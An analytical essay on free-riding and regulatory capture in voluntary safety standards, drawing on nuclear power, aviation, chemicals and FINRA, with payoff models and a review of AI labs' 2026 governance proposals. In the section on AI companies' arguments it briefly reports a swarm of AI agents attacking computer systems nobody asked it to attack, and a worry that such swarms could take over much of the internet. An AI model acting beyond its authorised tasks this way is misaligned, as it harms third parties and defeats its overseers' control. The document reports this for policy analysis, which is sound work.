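# Free-riding and regulatory capture in voluntary industry safety standards: evidence from nuclear power and aviation, and what it means for AI

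## Voluntary safety standards, free-riding and capture

A voluntary safety standard is a safety rule that firms agree to follow although no law requires them to. Chemical makers, nuclear operators and airlines have worked under such standards for decades. AI companies have signed several since 2023, and in late 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a standards body of their own.

Firms mostly take on these costs out of self-interest. In *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, Lenox (2003) writes that firms hope to head off regulation and fear lawsuits, boycotts and protests. Firms in one industry also share a reputation. After the 1984 accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands, other chemical companies' shares also fell. Firms have a "shared fate" when one firm's accident seriously harms every firm in the industry.

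Voluntary standards fail in two main ways. One is free-riding, in which some firms benefit from others' safety efforts, or from a shared good reputation, without bearing the cost. The other is a form of regulatory capture, in which the firms that write the rules write them to suit themselves.

### Four kinds of voluntary standard

The simplest voluntary standard is a company's own pledge. The company sets the terms, judges whether it has met them and can rewrite them later. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) says that under their pledges, frontier labs (companies that develop the most capable general AI models) define safety, test themselves and interpret the results, and that there is no body to which they must justify their decisions.

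A trade association code covers many firms. The association sets goals beyond the legal minimum and gives members guidance on reaching them. To enforce the code, some associations pay for outside verification, and others rely on peer pressure.

Committees write technical standards, which specify how to build, test or document a product. Governments sometimes give these standards legal weight. In the European Union, bodies such as CEN, CENELEC and ETSI write standards at the European Commission's request. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) explains that a company that follows a "harmonised" standard is presumed to conform with the EU's AI Act. The standard remains voluntary because the company may prove conformity some other way, but doing so is expensive.

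Finally, an industry can set up a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), which it runs or funds, to set and enforce rules for members. An SRO's distinguishing feature is the sanction, a penalty for breaking the rules such as a fine, expulsion, a higher insurance premium or publication of the offence.

These categories overlap somewhat, and the label "self-regulation" gives little indication of who does the checking. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to govern AI systems in use, distinguishes providers that only agree on practices from consortia that set up independent auditors or accredited laboratories. It also notes that the minimum standard set by voluntary governance "binds only the signatories".

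### Free-riding among ten firms

A hypothetical industry has ten firms and a 40 per cent chance of a serious accident each year, which is unrealistically high but keeps the arithmetic easy. An accident at any firm costs every firm 100. A safety practice costs a firm 10 a year, and each firm that adopts it lowers the chance of an accident by 2 percentage points.

A firm that adopts the practice alone pays 10 and cuts its expected loss by 2 (2 per cent of 100). It ends the year 8 worse off, while the other nine firms save 2 each and pay nothing. If all ten adopt, the chance of an accident falls by 20 percentage points, so each firm saves 20, pays 10 and ends up 10 ahead. But a firm that expects the other nine to adopt can do better still by not adopting, because it saves 18 and pays nothing.

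| One firm's yearly gain or loss | No other firm adopts | All nine others adopt |
|---|---|---|
| It adopts | −8 | +10 |
| It abstains | 0 | +18 |

Abstaining is better by 8 in both columns and for every number of adopters in between. Each firm therefore prefers to abstain, though all ten would gain if they all adopted.

Partial cooperation can survive if each participating firm believes that the arrangement would collapse without it. When six firms adopt the standard together, each spends 10 and saves 12, so each would lose a net gain of 2 if the arrangement collapsed. A seventh firm has no such reason to stay, because it could leave and still save the 12 that the other six provide. Six firms therefore pay for the standard, and the other four benefit without contributing. Lenox cites a similar model by the economists Segerson and Dawson, in which fear that the programme will fail keeps some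 firms in it, presumably those with the most to lose.

A penalty of more than 8 for abstaining would get every firm to join, but it is hard to find someone to impose it. An association has no power over firms that never joined, and antitrust law forbids its members to boycott a rival collectively or raise that rival's prices.

The AI industry has much the same structure. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), one developer's carelessness could devastate the whole industry, but competitors would bear most of the cost, so developers are likely to take too little care. AI companies also compete to be first, a complication the ten-firm example leaves out.

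In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models both forces. Three labs share a risk of catastrophe, and each considers only its own share of the risk it adds by moving faster. In the model, they go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months. A common rule on research spending would stretch that period to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 4.1 per cent. When one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the risk falls by less than it would under a common rule.

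In this baseline, the contest for commercial leadership explains about 65 per cent of the gap in catastrophe probability, averaged over the two orders of removing the forces from the model. The shared hazard explains the rest. If the probability at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the contest's share drops to 44 per cent. These are scenario numbers, not estimates of real risk. Gan also sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs choose to put half their computing power into research, so the contest accounts for whatever the other forces in the model cannot explain.

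Still, the point seems right in direction, and it affects how large penalties must be. In the ten-firm example, a penalty has to outweigh only a net cost of 8, but where skipping a precaution may also win a firm the market, the penalty has to outweigh that gain too. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but sets no penalties.

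### A badge that nobody checks

Suppose the ten firms now form an association whose members may display a badge. Customers and insurers trust the badge, so it is worth 5 a year to each member. Nobody checks whether members follow the safety practice.

A firm that stays out gains nothing. A firm that joins and complies gains 5 from membership and saves 2 on accidents, but pays 10 to comply, so it loses 3. A firm that joins without complying keeps the full 5. All ten firms therefore join and none complies. The association can report that the whole industry has signed up, but the chance of an accident stays at 40 per cent.

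Inspections alone would not fix this. If the association expelled every member that failed one, a firm would leave at no loss rather than comply at a loss of 3. Inspections start to work only when the badge is worth more than 8, because the heaviest penalty a voluntary body can impose is to take away the value of membership. Customers, insurers or a government can raise that value by refusing to deal with non-members, but then the pressure comes from outside the association.

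The badge is also worth more to some firms than to others. Say it brings 1 a year to a firm that people already trust because of its spotless record, and 9 to the firm with the worst record in the industry. The average is still 5. If the association charges a fee of 3, the spotless firm stays out and the worst one joins. This is adverse selection, the tendency of a programme with weak checks to attract the firms that most need its good name. The worst performers may also save the most by joining without complying, since compliance would often cost them the most.

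Lenox, who draws on studies of the American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, adds a legal motive. A company with a poor record can cite its membership in court as evidence that it was not wilfully negligent. That protection gives it less reason to spend money on safety, a problem economists call moral hazard. Some careful firms may not join, because being associated with careless members could damage their own reputations. Lenox calls these firms "loners" and the non-complying members "laggards", and uses "free riders" only for firms that neither join nor improve. In the broader sense of the term, laggards are also free-riding, because they benefit from a reputation that other members' efforts maintain.

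How long a badge can survive this depends on what outsiders can see. If customers could observe each firm's safety record, they would soon discount the badge, but they would also have had little need for it.

### What counts as capture

The discussion so far assumes that the rule itself is good. Regulatory capture means steering rules or their enforcement, whether public or private, towards the interests of the regulated firms and away from the public's. Most of the literature concerns public agencies and goes back to the economist George Stigler's 1971 article on regulation as something industries acquire for their own benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in that article.

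Scholars disagree about how broadly to define regulatory capture. Dal Bó's review of the field, *Regulatory Capture* (2006), gives two definitions, which Dickinson quotes in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). In the broad sense, capture is any process by which special interests affect state intervention. In the narrow sense, it is the process by which regulated monopolies come to manipulate the agencies meant to control them. The broad sense covers nearly all lobbying, including lobbying that improves a rule.

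Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, ask for more. On their definition, regulation must move away from the public interest consistently or repeatedly, and it must do so "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture should therefore:

- state what the public interest required, in a form that others could refute;
- show that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry;
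- show that the industry meant to cause the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

Under this test, evidence that an industry had a motive for seeking a rule, or benefited from it, does not prove capture. The test can cast doubt even on textbook cases, including one from early radio. In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the broadcast band, and later writers attributed this to the quiet influence of established broadcasters who wanted to keep competitors out. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, report that a re-examination found essentially no evidence for this account. Every major interest group, including listeners and manufacturers, had supported the decision.

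Such a strict test will miss real cases, since firms seldom write down an intention to harm the public. Carpenter and Moss accept this and argue that people currently diagnose capture too often. They may well be right, but Dal Bó found little evidence on capture's causes and consequences when surveying the field in 2006, and so little evidence is a weak basis for saying that capture is rare.

Capture also comes in degrees. It is weak if the regulation is still worth having after subtracting its costs and the loss caused by industry influence from its benefits, and strong if it is not. Weak capture is a reason to repair the rule, while only strong capture justifies abolishing it or replacing the regulator. Established firms may seek rules that keep newcomers out (entry-barrier capture), or firms may get rules and enforcement loosened (corrosive capture). Moss and Carpenter think corrosive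 capture is now probably much more common.

### How firms capture a public agency

The oldest explanations of regulatory capture rest on material interest. Firms lobby, and they support legislators who can then pressure the agency. They may also fund part of the agency's budget through fees, and they can offer its officials better-paid jobs later (the "revolving door"). Even an official who wants to serve the public may back away from a company that threatens years of litigation.

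Regulators can come to depend on an industry's knowledge without any bribe or threat. In the case of AI, Dickinson writes that agencies struggle to hire people who understand current systems, and that even expert staff lack the companies' inside knowledge of how they deploy and adjust those systems. Officials therefore ask the firms, which have a strong incentive to describe the problem in a way that favours rules they already satisfy. But relying on industry information does not by itself show capture. The political scientist Nolan McCarty, whose analysis Moss and Carpenter summarise, argues that in complex fields it can be an honest regulator's best option if the alternatives are a ban or no regulation.

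The subtlest form of capture works through unstated, shared assumptions about the world. Kwak (2014) calls this cultural capture in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, and proposes that it happens because regulators are more inclined to accept a position from people they see as members of their own group, people of higher status, and people in their social networks.

The support for this comes largely from experiments outside regulation. Swiss officer trainees trusted members of their own platoon more than members of other platoons, even though the army had assigned the platoons at random. In another experiment, people offered more money to players labeled "stars", a label the researchers had in effect assigned by chance. Kwak's evidence from regulation is suggestive. For example, 148 former employees of US financial regulators registered as lobbyists between 2009 and mid-2010. In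 one anecdote, during a visit to a large financial institution, an executive mistook a bank regulator for a member of the new consumer protection bureau, and the regulator replied, "No, I'm one of you."

None of this shows that an official's outlook changed a particular decision. There were respectable arguments for financial deregulation, and officials may simply have found them convincing. *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (Kwak, 2016) concedes that regulatory decisions always have several sufficient explanations and that data on officials' social lives are hard to find. Cultural capture also fits awkwardly with the requirement of intent, because the official acts in good faith and the firm may have done nothing more deliberate than be pleasant to deal with. It is probably best to treat cultural capture as a known risk that an agency can guard against, and to be cautious about using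 it to explain any single ruling.

### How firms capture a private committee

In a private standards committee, by contrast, the firms are the members, so they do not need to win over an outsider. A company can influence the text without breaking any rules by sending more engineers to more meetings than a university or a consumer group can afford to.

Private standard-setting also has weaker safeguards against capture. American agencies must publish proposed rules and take public comments, and courts can review their decisions. Moss and Carpenter credit such procedures with preventing the worst forms of capture. A private committee has them only if it chooses to adopt them. It may also have no legal duty to serve the public, and critics then have no mandate to hold it to.

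This matters most where the state relies on the committee's standards to regulate. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that the EU's AI Act relies unusually heavily on self-regulatory instruments compared with earlier EU rules, and that the standards for high-risk systems leave providers considerable discretion over how they comply. If a committee writes a weak harmonised standard, companies that follow it are still presumed to comply with the law.

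### Why the two failures need different remedies

Suppose that an accident also costs the public 1,000, and that a second safety practice would cost each of the ten firms 15 a year and lower the chance of an accident by 1 further percentage point for each firm that adopts it. If all ten adopt it, each firm saves 10 a year and pays 15, so the industry loses 50 a year while the public saves 100. The practice is worth adopting because the public gains more than the industry loses, but a committee of the ten firms would vote unanimously to leave it out of the standard.

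If that committee had the inspectors, published results and deterrent fines that the badge scheme lacked, all ten firms would adopt the first practice, and the chance of an accident would fall from 40 to 20 per cent. But the rules would still omit the second practice, which would have lowered the chance to 10 per cent, and an auditor who compared the firms' conduct with the rules would find nothing wrong.

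Firms that free-ride fail to follow good rules, whereas capture makes the rules themselves bad, even if firms follow them perfectly. Inspection and sanctions address free-riding but not capture, which depends on who writes the rules and who can overrule the writers. Stronger enforcement can even make capture worse, since an industry body strong enough to punish free-riders is also strong enough to impose rules that suit its leading members.

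### Three views of industry self-regulation

The most optimistic view is that firms with a shared fate can police one another if the group has sanctions its members fear. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes making an insurer the central body for this purpose in AI. Distrust of government regulation also adds to the view's appeal. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for example, opposes a centralised government regulator partly because powerful AI companies could capture it.

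Supporters of supervised self-regulation accept that an industry body may know more than any government department, but they want a public agency that must approve the body's rules and can overrule it. A more suspicious view is that leading firms back safety rules because the rules burden competitors more than themselves, a strategy known as raising rivals' costs. If this view is right, a strict standard is no more reassuring than a lax one.

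The disagreement is largely about facts: whether firms will punish a competitor without government backing, whether a public supervisor corrects an industry body or falls under the same influence, and whether a 
demanding rule requested by a large company reduces accidents or mainly reduces the number of competitors.

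## The case for firms policing one another

Officials depend on an industry for its inside knowledge, and companies can use that same knowledge to check one another's work. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* lists safety tasks for which only a frontier model's developer could take primary responsibility, such as checking training data for security vulnerabilities and hardening models against users who try to bypass their safeguards. An agency can order a lab to do this work but may struggle to tell whether the lab has done it well. Engineers from a rival lab, who do the same work every day, would be better able to judge it.

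Companies can also change their rules faster than a legislature can change the law. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes political institutions as slow compared with AI, writing that models went from barely being able to program to producing most of the leading labs' code in four years. A law drafted at the start of that period would probably have missed much of what matters now. But companies can loosen rules as quickly as they can tighten them, so speed helps the public only if something deters companies from weakening their safety rules.

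On the optimistic view, companies police one another. This part of the argument most needs defending, because competitors have obvious reasons to leave each other alone.

### Rees's theory of shared fate

The best-known account of how firms could police one another is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study of the US nuclear industry after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Within months of the accident, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded an institute to inspect one another's plants. Rees set out to explain why they submitted to these inspections.

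His explanation begins with executives' fear. The accident convinced them that the public would not distinguish well-run plants from badly run ones, so a second accident at any plant could end the whole industry. Each company was in that sense a hostage of the others, and even one with excellent plants now had a strong reason to care about the worst operator in the country.

Companies also needed to know how to run a reactor well, which fear alone could not teach them. In Rees's account, the industry worked out a shared idea of what a responsible operator does, which went beyond the regulations, and executives held each other to it. Rees calls this "communitarian regulation", and it relies on embarrassment more than fines. An executive may treat a fine as a business expense but will find it harder to face fellow executives whose companies are at risk because of a badly run plant. Inspectors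 who have worked in plants themselves can also judge things that are hard to write into a rule, such as whether managers take bad news seriously. Rees thinks peer pressure worked partly because the federal regulator backed the institute, so a company that defied its peers could expect harsher treatment from the government.

The ten-firm example shows roughly how large a shared loss must be to prevent free-riding. An accident there costs every firm 100, and a firm that spends 10 on the first safety practice saves itself only 2. If an accident cost each firm 600, perhaps because the government would close the whole industry, the practice would save the firm 12, and the firm would adopt it whatever the others did. The break-even point is a loss of 500, above which free-riding disappears even without inspectors. But a firm cannot lose more than it is worth. A start-up worth 300 would save only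 6 by adopting the practice, so it would still abstain, even though the accident would destroy it.

Below the break-even point, somebody has to inspect, and inspection has its own free-rider problem. When one firm complies, the other nine save 2 each, or 18 in all. If an inspection that makes a cheating firm comply costs 6, the nine would gain by sharing the cost, but no single firm would pay 6 to save 2. This is a practical reason for a central body that collects dues from every member and inspects them.

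### Reputation as a club good

Shared fate explains why firms would want their competitors to be safe, but it does not fully explain why a firm would join a scheme that constrains its own conduct. The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash offer an answer in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), which applies the economic theory of clubs to voluntary environmental programmes.

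A club good is something that many people can enjoy at once but that its owners can keep from outsiders, such as a private swimming pool. Potoski and Prakash argue that a voluntary programme's good name is a club good, because only members can use it. The cleaner air that a programme produces gives no company a reason to join, since everyone benefits from it. But if customers, regulators or neighbours treat members better, a company will accept the programme's rules in order to join.

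That deals with firms that would otherwise stay outside. Members who use a programme's name but ignore its rules are a separate problem, which Potoski and Prakash call shirking. They propose some combination of outside audits, published audit results and penalties to deter it. Stricter rules can earn a programme a better reputation, but they also make membership more burdensome and so may attract fewer firms.

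### How large a penalty has to be

In the ten-firm example, a firm gains 8 a year by cheating, so any penalty above 8 will deter it if the association always catches cheats. If the association catches them only half the time, the penalty has to exceed 16, because a cheat will pay half of it on average. In general, the penalty must be larger than the gain from cheating divided by the chance of detection.

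The right-hand column below adds a commercial race, in which a firm that skips the precaution also wins business worth 50.

| Chance of catching a cheat | Penalty must exceed | Penalty must exceed, with a race |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 8 | 58 |
| 1 in 2 | 16 | 116 |
| 1 in 4 | 32 | 232 |
| 1 in 10 | 80 | 580 |

Better inspection and heavier penalties can substitute for each other, up to a point. An association whose heaviest penalty is expulsion cannot make that penalty more severe at will, so it has to rely more on inspection.

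Expulsion also works slowly. Suppose there is no race, membership is worth 12 a year, and the association catches half of all cheats each year and expels them at the end of it. An honest member gains 4 a year over an outsider. A cheat gains 12 a year until it is caught, which takes two years on average, so it gains about 24 in total. The honest member's total gain overtakes the cheat's only in the sixth year. An electricity company that expects to run the same reactor for decades can wait that long, but an AI company may not if it expects the next two years to decide who leads the market.

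### The threat of a law

Firms may also regulate themselves because they expect someone else to do it if they don't. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) model this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. In their model, firms first choose how far to restrain themselves, and consumers then decide whether to spend time and money organising and lobbying for a law. If the firms have already done enough, the extra benefit of a law no longer justifies the effort, so consumers don't lobby for one.

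Firms that head off a stricter law by regulating themselves can leave the public better off. In the ten-firm example, an accident costs the public 1,000. A law requiring both safety practices would cut the chance of an accident by 30 percentage points, which is worth 300 a year to the public. Suppose the campaign for that law costs 120 a year. The public would net 180, so it would campaign. But if the firms all adopt the first practice on their own, the public gains 200 without campaigning. The law would then add only 100, less than the campaign costs, so nobody campaigns. The public is 20 better off than it would have been with the stricter law, and each firm nets 10 a year instead of 5. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett derive conditions under which self-regulation leaves everyone better off in this way, once they count the cost of political influence.

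The harder it is for the public to organise, the less the firms have to offer. If the campaign cost 250, a voluntary rule worth only 60 to the public would forestall the law. The public would still come out ahead by 10, but mainly because campaigning for the law would have left it with only 50.

Self-regulation does harm when the public overestimates it. Suppose all ten firms announce that they have adopted the first practice, but only five have. The public gains 100 but believes it has gained 200, so it doesn't push for a law that would have left it 180 better off. The case for letting self-regulation prevent a law therefore depends on outsiders being able to see what the firms do.

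Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett also looked for the effect in American data on toxic chemicals. They used membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation, and found that firms cut their releases more where membership was higher. That fits the theory, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that companies in those places have greener customers or managers.

### What the AI companies argue

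In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) use regulatory documents, incident statistics and case histories from aviation and nuclear power to draw lessons for AI, four from each industry. They conclude that industry consortia were key to improving safety in both industries, and that voluntary initiatives could put AI companies' expertise to similar use. They make five recommendations to AI consortia such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several frontier labs belong to. They make two more to national regulators, so they give the state a role, though they are fairly sympathetic to voluntary initiatives. Both industries also had public regulators while their consortia were at work, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement to credit to the consortia.

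The labs' own case became much more concrete in September 2026, when Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. He gives two reasons. AI systems have begun to speed up the development of their successors, and a swarm of AI agents at OpenAI attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet. He wants every frontier lab to act as if the incident had happened to it. This is an appeal to shared fate, but his need to make it suggests that not all the labs feel they share one yet.

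Amodei proposes three steps:

- Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators the kind of continuous access that employees have, so that they can check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments and can report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for the others.
- Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, partly because of antitrust law.
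- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

The first step is meant to make cheating visible, and the second to let a lab slow down without losing ground to its competitors. What Amodei calls a "race to the top" should induce the other labs to follow. He describes how it works in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such conversations, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have the same effect.

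This is club theory applied to a single firm. A good name attracts talent, so a rival that wants the same talent has to earn a similar name. The evidence is the recollection of a chief executive with an interest in the answer, but the mechanism is plausible because the industry competes so hard for researchers. It should work best for practices that recruits can see from outside, since a lab that quietly cut the time it spent on testing might not lose any researchers.

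OpenAI put more stress on acting before governments do. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an interview reported on 12 September that neither egos nor profit should stop the labs from working together (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*). Two days later he welcomed the idea of a federal framework but wrote that the labs need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman*). He also told staff that the leading labs should press ahead with standards even if the US government took no part, though he thought global coordination would need governments (李, *Altman再呼吁共建行业安全标准*).

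Two OpenAI documents from later that month indicate what such standards might contain. *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for common measurements and common procedures for reporting incidents. Curi (2026) adds in *OpenAI proposes new ways to track AI misalignment risks* that the procedures would cover incidents in testing as well as in public use. Common measurements would make cheating easier to detect, since an inspector cannot show that a lab fell short of a standard if every lab measures it differently. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further, stating that labs should have to document safety before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. Ideally, the documentation would be a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence about the risks. OpenAI concedes that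 it is difficult to make a safety case as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because models gain unexpected abilities as they improve.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that the labs have copied a form of supervision without the power to enforce it. Amodei cites banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Karpf replies that they are there only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also expects evaluators to end up applying for jobs at the lab, because the engineers beside them earn far more. His prediction about evaluators is a guess about a scheme that had barely begun, but he seems right about enforcement. An evaluator may well discover that a lab has broken a promise, but this deters the lab only if the discovery has consequences for the lab.

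### Voluntary practice as preparation for law

Amodei argues that voluntary steps should come first, but he does not claim they are enough. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports Amodei's warning in the November essay that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls voluntary steps a "no-brainer". He thinks government action is also necessary, but he is warier of it because it can destroy economic value and coerce people who doubt the risks and may turn out to be right. On this reasoning, a voluntary standard is a low-stakes trial, because companies can drop a useless one more easily than a legislature can repeal a law.

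Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* offers some historical support for this sequence. It finds that after an initial effort at self-governance, governments usually step in to develop and codify the rules. This shows only the order of events, and governments might have acted even without that effort. Embedded evaluators have so far gone from a voluntary commitment to a proposal for legislation. Anthropic committed to them in September 2026, the White House accord recommended similar steps, and by November Amodei was proposing them as one of five principles for legislation, alongside risk assessments, audits, limits on AI systems that improve themselves and a slower pace of development.

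In Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model, by contrast, the voluntary rule replaces the law. Both outcomes are possible, and how a company responds to a bill should help to distinguish them. A company that wants its voluntary practice to lead to a law will support making the practice compulsory, while one that wants to prevent a law will cite the practice as a reason not to pass one. However, a company that supports a bill may be acting out of self-interest rather than public spirit, because it already meets the requirement and wants its competitors to bear the same cost.

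### Conditions for mutual policing

The optimistic view does not predict that firms will police one another in every industry. It needs several conditions to hold together:

- **Few firms.** In a small industry, companies can watch each other, and a refusal to join is conspicuous. Frontier AI has few developers, but Amodei's third step is necessary because some of them lie outside any club that American labs could form.
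- **A shared fate that executives believe in.** If customers respond to an accident by moving from the careless firm to its competitors, one company's accident becomes another's opportunity.
- **Detection.** Inspectors have to see what a company does, which may differ from what it chooses to show them, and somebody has to pay for the inspections.
- **A costly penalty.** It must outweigh the gain from cheating even after allowing for the chance of escaping detection. Amodei's list of three steps includes evaluators who report incidents but no penalty for a lab that ignores them.
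- **A threat from outside.** When Stanton wrote in November 2026, AI legislation had largely stalled in the United States, but the Democrats were about to take control of Congress. If the theory is right, voluntary standards should grow stronger when a law looks likely and weaken when the threat recedes.

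## The case for a public supervisor over the industry body

An industry body has no power over firms that never join, and its members have little reason to write a rule that costs them more than it saves them. The members cannot easily fix either problem. Supporters of supervised self-regulation think an industry body works only when a public agency can approve its rules, change them, and enforce them if the body does not.

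Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) made this case for AI two years before the current proposals. It objects that a voluntary code is only as good as its weakest link and that nobody can enforce it. It argues that companies should help write the standards, but that the government should oversee the process and companies that break the standards should face penalties.

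An agency that can change the industry's rules can protect the public better than one that can only accept or reject them. In the ten-firm example, the second safety practice would cost the industry 50 a year and save the public 100, so a committee of the firms leaves it out. Suppose an agency can only accept or reject the committee's standard. If it rejects a standard that contains only the first practice, the public loses the 200 a year that the first practice is worth. The firms know this, so they can offer the weaker standard and expect the agency to approve it. An agency that can add the second practice to the standard avoids this problem, provided it knows enough to see that something is missing.

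### How FINRA works

Most of the AI proposals copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the SRO for American brokers. FINRA is a private non-profit that began work in 2007, succeeding a brokers' association founded in 1939. It operates under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets.

The Heritage Foundation (2017) explains that a broker must belong to FINRA to do business and must stop if FINRA revokes its membership. In the badge example, expulsion cost a firm 5 a year, and a firm would rather leave than comply. A broker that leaves FINRA has to close, so expulsion is a much heavier penalty and nobody can free-ride from outside.

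FINRA drafts its own rules. It consults 13 advisory committees with nearly 200 members from inside and outside the industry, its chief executive told Congress in *Statement Before the Subcommittee on Capital Markets* (Cook, 2023). It then files each proposal with the SEC, and the public can comment. Most proposals need the SEC's approval. Minor changes take effect at once, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them, according to *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026). Larger revisions often take a few months. The SEC seldom edits FINRA's rules, but it can add to them or delete from them, a power the agency in the ten-firm example needed.

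FINRA's staff examine its member firms, which numbered close to 3,400 in 2023, and watch trading for signs of misconduct. The SEC in turn examines FINRA, conducting more than 40 inspections and targeted reviews a year by Cook's count. Congress's auditors check the SEC's oversight of FINRA at least every three years.

When FINRA finds a violation, it can fine the firm, order it to repay customers, suspend it or bar it permanently. In 2015, by the Heritage Foundation's count, FINRA took 1,512 disciplinary actions against brokers, imposed $94 million in fines (about $62,000 per action) and ordered $97 million in restitution. FINRA keeps the fines but accounts for them separately and may spend them only on certain purposes, such as educating investors. A firm can appeal a decision within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

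The members pay for all this through fees, and FINRA must file any new fee with the SEC. Thomas puts FINRA's budget at $1.3 billion, almost as much as the SEC's. The government appoints no one to FINRA's board. Public governors, who cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm, hold 12 seats, and the industry holds 10.

The SEC's supervision was once much lighter. In the 1930s its chairman, William O. Douglas, said the stock exchanges would lead while the government kept a shotgun "behind the door", hoping never to use it. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC power over many more rules and disciplinary decisions. Courts have also moved toward closer supervision. In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court concluded at an early stage of the case that FINRA probably could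 not expel a member through a fast-track procedure before the SEC had reviewed the merits.

The courts object to Congress giving a private body coercive power without keeping a public official in control of it. The Cato Institute argues that a loosely supervised private body exercises public power without answering to the public, while tight supervision brings back the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. This seems right, and it counts against proposals that promise a regulator both strong enough to stop a product and able to move at the industry's pace. The problem is smaller for routine work such as updating a test, which a private body can do quickly because it doesn't put anyone out of business.

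### Escalating sanctions and a third party at the table

If an agency's only sanction is to close a company, it has little use against small offences. The agency will hardly ever close a company, and companies know that. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite address this problem in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), a book on how regulators should combine cooperation with punishment.

Ayres and Braithwaite propose a pyramid of sanctions. The regulator starts at the bottom, with persuasion. If the firm does not respond, the regulator warns it, then fines it, then prosecutes it, and finally suspends or revokes its licence. A firm that starts to cooperate moves back down. Each step makes the next one believable, so most firms should settle near the bottom, where enforcement is cheap and the two sides can still talk. Ayres and Braithwaite apply the same logic to whole industries. A government can begin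 by letting an industry regulate itself. If the industry abuses that freedom, the government can move on to approving firms' own rules and then to direct regulation.

The pyramid relies on officials who deal with the same firms for years and have discretion to forgive them, which favours capture as well as cooperation. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore propose adding a third party, an arrangement they call tripartism. A public-interest group, such as a union or a consumer organisation, would see all the information the regulator has, join its negotiations with the firm, and have the same right as the regulator to take the firm to court.

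This might help in the ten-firm example, where keeping the second practice out of the standard is worth 50 a year to the firms. If winning over the agency costs 30 a year in lobbying and job offers, capture is profitable. Having to win over a public-interest group for another 30 would raise the cost to 60, more than capture is worth. But if the firms found a group that cost only 10, the total would be 40 and capture would be profitable again. Ayres and Braithwaite anticipate this and want groups to compete for the seat, so that a tougher one can replace any group that has grown too friendly with the industry.

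Under tripartism, public interest groups need enough money and expertise to understand what the regulator shows them. In AI, some of the information would also be dangerous to share. FINRA's public governors are a partial version of the idea, but they sit on the board of the body they are meant to check and cannot enforce the law in its place.

### Proposals for an AI standards body

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI body modeled on FINRA. His proposal, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, would put the body under federal oversight, unlike the one the labs were planning among themselves later that year. Industry would probably provide most of the money, because the body would have to hire leading engineers and pay for large-scale tests. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source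 developers.

The body would choose a set of benchmarks and count any model that scored above certain thresholds as a frontier model. Developers would at first share these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs if it judged one necessary.

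Much depends on making the rules compulsory, but Hassabis sets no date for this. Until then, the body would have no more power than a trade association over a lab that stayed away. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said he understood the pragmatic case for starting this way, but wanted a precise timetable for making the rules mandatory and independent audits of companies' compliance. Kahn lists the heads of Microsoft and several other technology companies among the plan's supporters, and both Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. It is hard to tell from this whether the industry accepts the need for a strong regulator or expects a mild one.

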